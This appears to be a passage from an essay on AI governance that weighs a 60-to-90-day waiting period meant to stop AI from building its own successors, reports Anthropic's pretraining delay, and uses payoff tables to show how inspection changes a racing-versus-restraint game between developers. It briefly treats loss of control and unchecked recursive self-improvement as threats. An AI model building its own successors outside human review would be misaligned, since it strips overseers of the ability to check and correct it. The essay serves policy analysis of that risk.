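The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. It limits one use of a finished model, so it can work even if nobody knew before training how capable the model would be. Researchers could study the model during the wait, before it helped to design anything, which would give the delay option value. But after the 60 to 90 days, the company can proceed unless the agency intervenes, even if nobody has learned much. The standards in the fifth principle would have to serve as the main release condition, and nobody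 has written them yet.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version to itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if its security is not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work.

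Anthropic held back in November even though it had dropped the promise in February. That deserves some credit, but the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

### When holding back pays

OpenAI says it paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A simple game shows why this matters. Two developers each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the results for one developer, and the game is the same for the other.

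| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two developers do best if both hold back, because they still get safe AI, only a little later. If both race, each may gain something, but they share a risk of disaster. A developer that holds back alone loses its market and may suffer the disaster anyway.

Let p be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when:

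4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

Two developers who both prefer restraint may therefore both race, because neither is sure enough of the other. More rivals make this more likely. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each is 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, and one racer is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the developer should race even though it trusts each rival a good deal.

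Racing alone could be worth 5 instead of 3 if the winner would dominate the market or gain a lasting military advantage. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Each side would do better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the first version an assurance game.

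AI developers' beliefs about the danger partly determine which game they are in. A developer has no reason to value racing alone at 5 if they think it would probably end in loss of control. Good evidence of danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any treaty, and evidence that the danger is small would do the reverse.

A law can change the payoffs more directly. If a court imposed a penalty worth 2 on anyone who raced, racing alone would yield 3 instead of 5, and if both sides raced, each would get 0 instead of 2. Restraint would then be the better choice if there were any chance that the other side would also show restraint. This is the best argument for Amodei's view that voluntary measures are not enough. OpenAI similarly wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. But an American law would not bind a Chinese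 developer, so the game between countries would remain.

### What inspection adds

Countries that cannot impose penalties on each other can still inspect. Suppose both sides agree to restrain, and inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Both then get 2. Cheating a partner who would otherwise restrain pays 5 − 3d in the second game, which is less than 4 once d is above one third. Inspection also protects the side that keeps the agreement, since it gets 2 instead of 0 when it catches the other. The table shows how likely the other side's restraint must be before restraint is the better choice:

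| Chance of catching a racer in time | Racing alone pays 3 | Racing alone pays 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 67% | Never enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Inspectors need to catch only half of all cheats to make the prisoner's dilemma as manageable as the assurance game was without inspectors. But these figures assume that inspectors catch the cheat before it gains a decisive lead. If they caught it later, the honest side would still get close to 0.

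Present arrangements are far from this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who distrusts Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The developer accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

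Requiring companies by law to report their training plans, with penalties for lying, could be a simple form of verification. Companies would have less reason to lie, and rivals could rely on the reports somewhat. Inspectors could check reports of the largest training runs against a data centre's chips and electricity use. They would need people inside the company to check that it was observing a waiting period, because using a model for safety research looks much the same from outside as using it to build a successor.

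Embedded evaluators could do this if companies let them see enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the evaluators but reports that laboratories are not giving them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law without being candid. Both problems would be worse between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

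### The case against slowing down

Some opponents object to giving anyone the power to slow AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this argument in a response quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for frontier laboratories to help the companies that can afford many lawyers, because they would write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

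These are serious objections. An official who could block any training run would have great power over a company and might use it for political ends. Amodei's plan offers some protection, since the authorities would have to follow clear procedures, and states could set stricter rules if a federal agency became too friendly with the industry. A small company would be exempt until it approached the frontier, but it would then face the full burden just as it began to threaten the leaders, so Le Pogam may be right about the effect on competition. OpenAI itself argues that competition gives users more choice and keeps power from concentrating.

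Others object that restraint lets someone else take the lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its own, according to the same article. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, a six-week delay could use up 12 to 23% of the lead over China. A 90-day wait before each new generation could use up a quarter to a half of it each time, although the loss would be smaller in practice because other work would continue.

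Amodei himself uses a version of this argument against stopping AI development entirely. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds.

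The first reason concerns who would be bound by a pause, and it would be much weaker if China stopped too and inspectors could confirm it. The second is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. The third matters most, and thezvi complains that Amodei asserts it without explaining why he believes it. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would, the dispute is largely about verification, but if he would not, better inspection would not settle it, and he would need to show that safe development is possible before asking everyone else to accept the risk.
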